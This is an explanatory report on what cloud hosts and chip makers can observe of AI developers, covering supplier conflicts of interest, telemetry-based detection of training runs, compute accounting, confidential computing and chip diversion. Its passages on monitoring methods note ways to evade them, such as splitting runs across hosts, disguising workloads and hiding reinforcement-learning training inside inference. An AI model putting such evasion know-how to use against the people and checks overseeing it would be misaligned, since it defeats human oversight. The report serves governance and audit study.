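# What cloud and chip suppliers can see of AI developers, and how their conflicts of interest affect audits

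## Who supplies computing power to AI developers, and on what terms

Developers of large AI models, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, need far more computing power than they own, so they depend on other companies for it. Cloud hosts such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centres and rent out the machines inside them, and chip makers such as Nvidia design the processors. A supplier can see a good deal about how a developer uses its equipment. Several suppliers also own part of the developers they serve, resell those developers' products and build competing models.

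A supplier's commercial ties to AI developers affect both whether it has information useful for safety monitoring and whether it has conflicts of interest that weaken audits. Safety monitoring means watching training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, loss of control, theft of models or breaches of safety commitments. Audit independence means that an auditor has no interests that could bias its findings, or appear to, and financial regulators have long had legal tests for it. The US Federal Trade Commission studied the ties between suppliers and developers in 2025, and they have grown greatly since. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable hosting and computing commitments, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). By 10 November 2026 its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for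 computing, came to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

### Training, inference and accelerators

A large language model is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. Software first splits a huge body of text and code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then run further rounds of training on worked examples, or on tasks that a checker can score.

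Nearly all of this arithmetic consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, which a machine can break into many small multiplications and do at the same time. An accelerator is a processor built for that job. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), Google designs its own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon has one named Trainium. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, and training them on one would take far too long, so developers split the job across many thousands. The chips constantly swap partial results, so they need to be close together on a fast network. Colossus 1, the SpaceX data centre in Memphis whose whole capacity Anthropic hired in May 2026, has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of power capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

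Inference is running the finished model with its parameters fixed. The model computes one token of the answer from the prompt, the program adds that token to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run. But people and programs request answers all day, so a developer keeps many copies of the model running at once, and the load on them rises and falls with demand.

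Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. According to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), at least 66 per cent of that went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27 per cent went to serving paying customers. Anthropic manages its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so a rented machine can be used for more than one kind of work. The company does not publish how it divides that work among the four families of chip it uses: Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs.

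Younger AI companies rent computing power because they lack the cash and credit history that let Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta buy chips and build data centres, according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026, about as much electricity as all the homes in Chicago use, and aimed to double that in 2027. To reach these targets, it signed dozens of contracts, some with former cryptocurrency miners and data-centre start-ups.

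### Host, chip maker, financier

A supplier can play three roles for a developer. As host, it provides the building, power, cooling and network, installs the machines and keeps them running. As chip maker, it designs the accelerators and much of the software that drives them, and sells the accelerators to hosts or directly to developers. As financier, it buys the developer's shares, lends the developer money or guarantees its debts.

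Amazon and Google each supply Anthropic with chips, hosting and financing. Microsoft provides hosting and financing to AI developers. Nvidia and AMD make chips and invest in developers, as does Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs and leases equipment to Anthropic. SpaceX's AI subsidiary, formerly xAI, rents out data centres full of Nvidia GPUs.

The big cloud companies resell Claude to their own customers, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). They also train models that compete with Claude. Anthropic's prospectus describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and warns shareholders that such ties could create conflicts of interest.

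### Stakes and spending commitments

Anthropic's ties to its suppliers are the best documented, because it is the first of the standalone frontier developers to sell shares to the public. It published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2 and 10 November, and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The October version put Anthropic's commitment to Google at no less than $114.5 billion; a week later the figure was $121.3 billion, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

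The main ties are below. The Amazon and Google stakes are Bloomberg's calculations from the October filing, carried by Hindustan Times, and predate the share sale. The contract dates come mostly from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The AMD figures come from a September draft of the prospectus, which CNA covered in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. "Placement" means the $26 billion private sale of shares alongside the public offering. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC all bought shares in it, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

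| Supplier | Developer | Financial interest in the developer | Developer's spending with the supplier | Rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | About $23bn invested, up to $20bn more tied to targets; stake of at least 6.6%; cap of 14.99%, which Google can waive; placement | At least $121.3bn, April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes |
| Amazon | Anthropic | About $18bn invested, up to $15bn more on conditions; stake of about 9%, plus notes convertible into about 11%; cap of 12%, which Amazon can waive | At least $110bn, to April 2036 | Yes |
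| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5bn pledged in 2025; placement | At least $44.9bn, from November 2026 | Yes |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | None reported | Up to $120.5bn, to 2029 | Yes (Grok) |
| Broadcom | Anthropic | Up to $42bn of convertible notes against lease payments; placement | About $161bn of equipment leases | No |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10bn pledged in 2025; placement | Mostly indirect, through hosts that buy its chips | Yes (open models) |
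| AMD | Anthropic | Pledge to buy up to $5bn of stock; placement | Capacity expected to exceed $20bn | No frontier model |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Investor | Close to half of OpenAI's $34bn in costs | Yes |

Amazon lent Anthropic about $6.2 billion under agreements of 2023 and 2024 through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. The notes now convert into 1.84 billion shares. Converting them all would have given Amazon roughly a fifth of the company before the listing, well above its 12 per cent cap, but Amazon has the right to waive that cap. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) cites court documents that put Google's holding at roughly 14 per cent. Bloomberg gives a lower figure, which counts every share that existing notes and options could create and leaves out an early $300 million investment.

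Both companies hold a nonvoting class of Anthropic stock, but US disclosure rules define a company's principal holders and related persons by voting securities. *Adding it Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), points out that Anthropic's largest relationships therefore fall outside the parts of the prospectus meant for related parties. It also compares the prospectus with the counterparties' 2026 filings and counts eighteen ties, only four of which are named on both sides. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers to a $20 billion funding commitment to "a private company". An outsider has to piece these interests together from several companies' filings.

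OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, and much less of its position is public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which is both its largest supplier of computing power and one of its investors. OpenAI now has other suppliers. Amazon told investors in its first-quarter results for 2026 that OpenAI had committed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity from 2027, and that Anthropic would secure up to five. Amazon (2026) reported that OpenAI signed a further agreement with its cloud business in the third quarter. Amazon's Bedrock service sells models from both developers, which compete with each other and with Amazon. Oracle is due to share the cost of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre plan, with OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm MGX.

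### Circular spending

Critics describe deals like these as circular. Suppose a host buys $10 billion of a developer's new shares, and the developer spends the $10 billion renting the host's machines. The cash returns to the host, which now owns the shares and reports $10 billion of revenue, and the developer has received computing power. If running the machines cost the host $6 billion, it has in effect paid $6 billion for shares priced at $10 billion.

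A discount can support a developer much as an equity investment does, without any shares changing hands. A host that charges $7 billion for capacity it could sell elsewhere for $10 billion has given the developer $3 billion of support that won't appear in a list of shareholders. The host usually wants something in return, such as a long commitment. Anthropic's accounts give an idea of what such a commitment is worth. In the third quarter of 2026, the company bought $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term terms, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. That purchase was one of the main reasons it went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million.

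Actual deals are more complicated than the $10 billion example but follow the same pattern. In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of the money on their clouds. In November 2025 Microsoft pledged up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, including up to a gigawatt on Nvidia systems, as Asianet Newsable reported in *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. Nvidia's investment helps Anthropic pay Microsoft, which needs Nvidia's chips to supply the capacity.

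Supplier investments cover only part of the $900.9 billion. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and is due at least $110 billion, while Google has invested $23 billion and is due $121.3 billion, so each has invested less than 20 cents for every dollar it is due. Anthropic must get the rest from customers, who brought in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, and from other investors and lenders.

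At the end of September, Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years. A 10 per cent fall in that value would be a paper loss of about $24 billion, or roughly two years of Anthropic's minimum payments. Whatever Amazon's engineers might notice about Anthropic's training runs, its shareholders have a larger financial interest in Anthropic's reputation than in its payments for computing power.

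### Who can walk away

Most of the big contracts oblige Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in its draft prospectus, and similar terms apply at Amazon. Anthropic can cancel the Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals only if the supplier commits a serious breach. But about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total in the 2 November amendment was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval.

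The SpaceX contract differs in that its non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic expected to be paying about $3.1 billion a month by then. This creates a conflict of interest because SpaceX owns a competing chatbot and will be able to withdraw a very large block of Anthropic's computing power within three months, although it would lose a lot of revenue by doing so. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the yearly value of each commitment as a share of the supplier's own revenue, which was 63 per cent for SpaceX and 39 per cent for Broadcom, compared with 4.1 per cent for Alphabet, 2.1 per cent for Microsoft and 1.5 per cent for Amazon. For Nscale, a young data-centre company to which Anthropic has committed $44.6 billion, it was about 23 times revenue. Suppliers that small can hardly afford to lose Anthropic as a customer,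 while Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon could manage without its payments.

Chip makers have taken on risks that banks would normally carry. Under a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which drew on reporting by Fortune. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for too little, Broadcom covers part of the gap, up to about $43 billion. The deal fits Anthropic's wider plan to lease chips directly and place them in dedicated data centres that others operate for it. The chips' owner, their designer and the data centre's operator can then be three different companies, none of which has to be a large cloud provider that sells its own models.

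## What a cloud host can see of training and deployment

A company that runs a data centre for an AI developer knows who the developer is, which machines it has, how much electricity they draw and how much data they pass to one another. It usually doesn't know what the machines are computing, but engineers can recognise a large training run by its distinctive repeating pattern in measurements that hosts already take to keep their equipment working.

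Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, made the original case for using these measurements in oversight. They compared hosts with banks, which keep records on their customers, look into suspicious activity and turn business away when the law requires it. They argued that hosts could do the same for AI and could also help protect models from theft. They based their account of what hosts record on published privacy policies and six interviews with commercial hosts. They concluded that a host could use data that hosts mostly collect already to learn what kind of job a customer is running and how much computation it uses, without reading the customer's code. Inferring the kind of job from telemetry, the automatic measurements of equipment in use, is called workload classification, and estimating the number of arithmetic operations is called compute accounting.

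A US executive order required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations until the government rescinded the order in January 2025. Researchers still use that threshold as a test case.

### Four levels of data

The least detailed data a host has about a customer are in the account and the contract. The host's sales, finance and fraud staff hold the customer's name, billing address, bank details, tax number and login IP addresses. They need these to send bills, check credit and meet legal duties, which in some places include know-your-customer rules. The billing system also records the type and number of machines and how many hours the customer has them. A customer can fake some of the identifying details but can hardly fake the number of machines, because the host installed them.

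In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought that a customer who ordered tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network was much more likely to be doing large-scale training. Serving a popular model now also takes huge clusters, so a host can tell little from the size of an order about how the machines will be used.

At the level of the cluster, a group of linked machines, the host measures network traffic and electricity. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper with co-authors from Huawei Cloud, describes a common way to record the traffic. The network switches copy part of each packet to a separate storage server. The log shows each data flow's start time, duration and size, the machines it ran between and the switches it crossed. Network engineers want this log because one slow link can hold up thousands of chips. The paper cites research that blamed network congestion for more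 than 81 per cent of slowdowns in large training jobs. Hosts also meter the data going into and out of the cluster, and some charge for it.

Facilities staff watch electricity use because training can make it swing sharply. An ordinary cloud data centre runs millions of small jobs, so its total power use changes slowly, over minutes or hours. In a training cluster, tens of thousands of GPUs start and stop together. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, reports that a large cluster can shed 80 to 95 per cent of its load within a fraction of a second, and do so every few seconds.

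Inside each machine, the accelerators report their own load, memory use, temperature, clock speeds and power draw. Nvidia's chips have provided these readings for about a decade, and collecting them once a second does not measurably slow the customer's job (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Operations engineers use them to find failing chips and idle capacity, and Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have all published research on such data from their own clusters. Whether a host can collect the readings depends on who controls the machine's software. A host that runs the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical computer among customers, is well placed to collect them. A customer that rents the bare machine installs its own operating system, so the host must either trust readings that pass through the customer's software or measure from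 outside.

The most revealing level is the job itself, which includes the code, training data, settings, model parameters, users' prompts and the model's answers. Hosts do not normally collect any of this. Heim and colleagues found that hosts' terms allow them to access customer content only with permission, to keep the cluster working, or when legally compelled. Internal audit systems typically record which employee opened what, when, and on whose authority.

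How close a host gets to this level depends on the service. Jiang and colleagues describe engineers who know which machines each tenant has rented, but not how many jobs it is running on them or how it has set them up. By contrast, *L4* (2025) describes a managed training platform that handles hundreds of training jobs a day. The customer submits a job, and the platform assigns the machines and storage, prepares the software and starts the run. The platform's engineers then analyse the job's logs to find out why runs fail. A developer that uses such a service shows its host much more than one that rents bare machines, because it wants someone else to fix the crashes.

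### How engineers tell training from inference

In each turn of the training loop, the accelerators calculate separately and then pool their results before the next turn begins. They draw much more power while calculating than while waiting for the network. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a turn as lasting between about two-thirds of a second and two seconds, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second throughout the run. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) measured the same pattern on a small scale. It recorded eight machines training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and their power draw traced a square wave, with regular drops across all eight.

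Network traffic follows the same cycle. The developer sets a fixed division of the model and data among the chips at the start, so each chip exchanges data with the same few other chips throughout. Each cycle ends in a burst of traffic as the chips pool their results. Meanwhile, very little data passes between the cluster and the internet.

Servers running inference don't work in step with one another. Each server handles many requests at once, adding new ones and dropping finished ones at every token, which spreads its power fluctuations over a wide band of frequencies. Each new prompt causes a short power spike, because reading a prompt takes more power than writing the answer. Requests arrive when users send them, and prompts and answers have to travel in and out of the cluster.

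Heim and colleagues describe how a host could turn these differences into a routine check. The host would list the clusters large enough to train a frontier model, run known jobs on them and record the telemetry. It would use this labelled data to set thresholds by hand or to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. When a customer rented one of these clusters, the host would ask what it was for, compare the answer with the classifier's output and follow up any mismatch.

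Researchers have since tested several parts of this scheme. Jiang and colleagues used switch traffic from a platform in daily use. Rahman and Tajdari used GPUs' own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the electricity meter of a whole data centre.

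| Study | Signal | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Traffic at the network switches | Jobs on a production platform, in records as short as one minute | All training jobs recognised |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU readings, once a second | 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy on whether a job is training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one GPU's power cables, 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings, from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy on training, inference or non-AI |
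| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole data centre, at least twice a second | Simulated five-minute recordings | At least 96% of training runs caught, with 1% false alarms |

The perfect score in the top row is weak evidence that the program can classify jobs, because the platform exists to train models and all its jobs were training. The program had to work out which of tens of thousands of GPUs belonged to which job. It did this by grouping chips that exchange data and then merging groups that sit in the same set of machines. More important for oversight, it also uses pauses in the traffic to find where each step of the training loop ends, and rebuilds the timeline of the run with an error of less than 0.3 per cent. A host with ordinary switch records can therefore follow a customer's training run step by step, including stalls, without the customer's help. The platform has used the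 system since October 2024.

Rahman and Tajdari did have to separate training from other work. Their classifier combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts a job by a series of simple tests on the readings. It caught 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other jobs. For a host with many customers, that could mean many false alarms. If 20 of its 1,000 jobs were training, the classifier would flag all or nearly all of them, along with about 30 of the other 980, so three flags in five would be wrong. Heim and colleagues had warned that an earlier classifier's 5 per cent error rate might be too high if flags led to reports to a regulator. A host can reduce false alarms by looking only at customers with enough machines to matter.

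The classifier also stayed more than 90 per cent accurate when the researchers trained it on one model of data-centre GPU and tested it on another, which matters to hosts that buy new chips every year. But customers can split or disguise their jobs, and accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads.

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe measures the current in a cable, which the customer cannot edit, so it does not rely on the customer's software. Their classifier decides whether a recording comes from AI work, and then whether that work is training or inference. The clearest sign of training was the step in which the chip updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits that step, so processor activity briefly drops. They tested the classifier on models it had not been trained on, which had between 4 and 21 billion parameters and ran on a single chip. A frontier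 model runs on thousands of chips that have to wait for one another.

Kimpson and colleagues come closest to the scale that matters, but with the weakest evidence. The power cycle of a real training run changes frequency as chips heat up or a link slows down, so a test for one fixed frequency misses it. They used a method from sonar that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second, which makes it cheap to install. But a mathematical model generated every recording, including those of the inference that the detector had to reject. Their main tests also assume that the swings in power reach the meter unsmoothed. Hosts have good engineering reasons to smooth them, which is the purpose of *EasyRider*, and equipment of that kind could weaken the signal at the meter even if nobody is trying to hide anything. The detector responds to any load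 with a training-like cycle, so some jobs unrelated to AI would trigger it too.

None of the three studies that separated training from inference used recordings from a large working data centre. Hosts have such recordings and know which customer was running on which machines, so they are better placed than these researchers to build a good classifier.

### Counting the computation

A host estimates how much computation a customer has used by multiplying the number of accelerators, the peak speed of each, the time in seconds and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips achieve. Utilisation falls well short of 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

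If a customer rents 100,000 accelerators for 33 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster can perform at most 2.85 × 10²⁶ operations. At 30 per cent utilisation the total is 0.86 × 10²⁶, and at 50 per cent it is 1.43 × 10²⁶. The run crosses a legal threshold of 10²⁶ at about 35 per cent utilisation, and the host cannot tell from the contract whether the customer reached that level.

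The uncertainty matters only between day 24, when this cluster would pass 10²⁶ operations at 50 per cent, and day 39, when it would do so at 30 per cent. Before day 24 the host can be confident that the customer is below the threshold, and after day 39 that the customer has used enough computation to exceed it. A bigger cluster shortens this window. If the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 had the same peak speed and ran at 34 per cent, the site would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days.

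Heim and colleagues used that 34 per cent in their example, in which around 60,000 Nvidia H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Their figures imply a peak of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip. With a peak of 10¹⁵, the same cluster would reach 1.6 × 10²⁶. Peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers that the chip multiplies, so one honest estimate can be more than 50 per cent higher than another even if both assume the same utilisation.

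A host can estimate a customer's computing work more accurately by measuring it than by relying on the contract. Counters inside the accelerators record how many instructions they have executed, and the traffic to and from memory gives another estimate. Power draw helps where the host cannot read the chips, although it does not rise in proportion to the work done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes power sensors outside the customer's control for this purpose. Its list of unsolved problems includes predicting the best utilisation a given job could achieve on a given cluster and the power it should draw.

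Even a perfect count of the operations a developer runs gives only an upper limit on the size of any one training run. The developer could have used those operations for one large model, a dozen small ones, failed experiments or a month of inference for its users. A host that also classifies workloads can exclude the inference, but it still has to decide which stretches of training belong to the same model.

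*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stricter form of accounting, designed for governments that distrust one another. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and inspectors test the register by re-running parts of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the chip-hours, too few remain for a secret training run. The scheme needs access to code, which commercial hosts do not have, and trusted facilities that nobody has built.

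### Work spread over several hosts

If a developer rents from five hosts, each host sees only part of its work. The developer could also deliberately split a training run among hosts to keep each part under a reporting threshold, as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that hosts could catch this together. They report no experiment. Their argument assumes that fewer than ten hosts can train a frontier model, and that those hosts record the relevant measurements, know who their customers are, and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. It also assumes that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, since a model that takes three years or more would be outdated by the time it was finished.

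Seferis and Fist's method uses only thresholds, which a host applies to each job's total operations, its speed in operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines. The host labels a job as training if all three are above their thresholds, and as potentially training if only one or two are. The threshold for operations is deliberately low, at about 10²⁴, because many small jobs may add up to a large one. The host then adds up each customer's flagged jobs over every stretch of time, whether they ran one after another or side by side with heavy traffic between them. A human inspector reviews any customer whose combined jobs exceed 10²⁶ operations or run fast enough to finish a frontier model within three to four years. Seferis and Fist accept that some innocent customers will be inspected, because they want to avoid missing a guilty one.

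The speed limit is very low by current standards. To perform 10²⁶ operations in three years, a customer needs a steady 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is the peak output of roughly 1,060 accelerators of the kind in the worked example. Colossus 1 is about 200 times larger. Anthropic and OpenAI would exceed the limit every day at every sizeable host they use. The method can therefore expose an unknown customer that is assembling a frontier-scale run, but a regulator would learn nothing new from it about the developers that everyone is already watching.

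The assumption that there are fewer than ten hosts is also out of date. Developers now rent from many smaller companies as well as the big clouds, and having more hosts makes it harder to get them all to report in the same format to the same place. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that hosts were only partly doing this when they wrote. They also acknowledge that if developers learn to train a frontier model in parts that hardly communicate, the traffic between sites will no longer reveal the training. The experiments they cite had achieved this only for models about a thousand times smaller than frontier models.

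### Whole sites and developers' own data centres

When a developer hires an entire site, the host can attribute all the machines and electricity use to one customer, and no other tenant's jobs affect the meter readings. But the host may know less about what happens inside. Where a developer leases its own chips and another company houses them, that operator may look after the building, power and cooling while the developer runs the machines and network. The electricity meter could then be the operator's only useful instrument, which is why results like those of Kimpson and colleagues matter even though their data are simulated.

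Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta train models in their own data centres, without a separate host. Each therefore holds the telemetry on its own training and has a reason to worry about what it shows. Heim and colleagues wanted their rules to cover such companies, so that no developer could avoid the rules by calling its computing internal use. Without such coverage, oversight through hosts would reveal more about developers that rent computing, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, than about competitors that own their data centres.

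### Training that looks like inference

Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a checker scores the attempts. Much of the computing is inference, which generates the attempts. Short phases of training then adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A developer can run inference and training on separate groups of machines, and a host that looked at just the inference machines might see only a model answering questions.

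*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for oversight, because developers can now make models more capable by fine-tuning them and by letting them compute for longer on each answer. The experiments above do little to ease this concern. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three forms of fine-tuning, and Rahman and Tajdari list supervised training and fine-tuning in several arrangements, but neither pair lists reinforcement learning.

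Outgoing network traffic might still give the host a clue. A model serving customers sends its answers out of the data centre, while a model being trained by reinforcement learning sends most of its answers to a grader inside it. But a developer's own staff and software agents also use its models heavily, often without sending much outside, and a host would struggle to tell that use from training.

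### When the host runs the model

The customer discussed so far is a developer that installs its own software on rented machines. Amazon's Bedrock and the equivalent services at Google and Microsoft offer ready-made models to other businesses, and the host can run those models itself. Heim and colleagues left such services out of their proposal.

On rented machines, a user's prompt arrives encrypted and the developer's software decrypts it. The host owns the computer, so an engineer with enough privileges could in principle read the text from its memory. Contracts and audit logs discourage this, and the host has no routine reason to look. In a managed service, the host's own software receives the prompt, passes it to the model and returns the answer, so the host's systems routinely handle readable text. The terms of the service determine whether the host keeps this text, for how long, and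 whether the model's developer can see it.

Whoever receives prompts and answers can look for signs of abuse, for example by running a classifier over the text to find malware or fraud, or by noticing when one account sends thousands of similar requests. On rented machines the developer has to do this, because the host handles only encrypted traffic. On a managed service the host can do it, and the developer learns of misuse only to the extent that the host passes on the text or alerts. This may affect a large part of the paid use of Claude, since resellers bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Hosts already have some legal duties of this kind, such as detecting and reporting child sexual abuse material.

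Amazon, Google and Microsoft each rent machines to an AI developer and also run a managed service that offers the same developer's finished models to outside customers. Each can track how activity on its rented machines rises and falls during a training run without reading the data. Through the managed service, it can also read what customers ask a model, but it can't learn from this how the developer trained the model. The host can't see in either role what the developer's own employees and agents do with unreleased models, because that work runs on rented machines under the developer's software.

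### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing can keep the host from seeing inside a job at all. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to use it, and whoever controls the machine can then read its memory. A chip with confidential computing keeps the data readable only inside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the host's software cannot access. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, as do server processors from AMD and Intel.

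Before it sends anything secret, the customer needs evidence that the protected area is real, and attestation provides it:

1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software loaded in the protected area. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters any part of the code.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key stored inside it.
3. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's public records and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expected.
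4. If both match, the customer sends the key that unlocks its data.

A regulator could use the same procedure to check that a developer ran a particular safety test on a particular model, or left a certain dataset out of training, without learning anything else. Heim and colleagues saw this as the main way to check such details, since the alternative is to let the host read code and data, but they noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated the technique in production. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still counted it among the technologies with unsolved problems and thought that some insecure chips might need replacing.

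Even with confidential computing, the host would bill for the machines, meter the building and in many cases run the switches, so it could still classify jobs and count operations. Some of those outside measurements can also reveal more than the type of job. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that recovered the design and parameters of neural networks from their physical emissions, and others that reconstructed users' text by observing which of a model's specialised sub-networks handled each token. A developer whose host sells a competing model has reason to care about such leaks.

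The attestation also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could sign false statements in that chip's name. The chip maker vouches for the key, so a developer that no longer has to trust its host still has to trust Nvidia, AMD or Intel.

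## What a chip maker can see after the chips are sold

A chip maker that sells its chips outright usually cannot see where they go or how they are used. The electricity meter, the network switches and the hypervisor belong to whoever runs the data centre, and the chip maker may have no contract with that company. Nvidia's chips typically go into computers that other manufacturers build and sell on to clouds and data centres. Some have ended up in China despite US export controls. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

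Nvidia still learns about the companies that use its chips in five ways:

| Channel | What the chip maker learns | Can the customer refuse? | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and allocation | Buyer, type and number of chips, delivery address | No, but it can buy through a middleman | As soon as someone moves or resells the chips |
| Fleet-management software | Load, power, temperature, errors, rough location | Usually | Within minutes, if the customer switches it off |
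| Fault reports and returns | Which parts fail, and how | Yes, but it may lose help with repairs | Over months |
| Engineering support | How a customer trains its models, and how efficiently | Yes, by doing the work alone | When the customer starts on its next model |
| Joint chip design | What a developer expects to need | Yes, by taking the standard chip | Over years |

### Orders and allocation

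Customers order chips well before they switch them on, so a chip maker can see early from its orders how much capacity each buyer is adding. It learns less about developers that rent chips, because the buyer on record is often a host such as Microsoft or SpaceX.

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, show that sales records can be of little use for tracking chips after delivery. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates smuggling, linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, testified that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China (WKYU, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Nvidia looked into the shipments itself. Its chips often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them, and Huang said that Nvidia "got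 the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025.

On 29 October 2026 Huang told Bloomberg, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one." CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* compares that remark with his later testimony to House committees, in which he did not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. Two days after the House testimony, he told the Senate that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's knowledge may also have come partly from the government. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator is demanding Commerce Department letters that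 would show what officials told the company.

An on-site count of chips can be faked, and even an accurate one shows only what was there on the day of the visit. US prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers, partly by showing inspectors dummy server shells and shipping the real machines onward. Bloomberg also found Nvidia servers in a Shanghai data centre. Their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had shipped them to a Malaysian customer it did not name, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

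Governments can make sellers collect more information about their customers. US licences for chip sales to China require the seller to identify and document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these checks as very hard to carry out, because shell companies can hide the real buyer and buyers can redirect chips after import.

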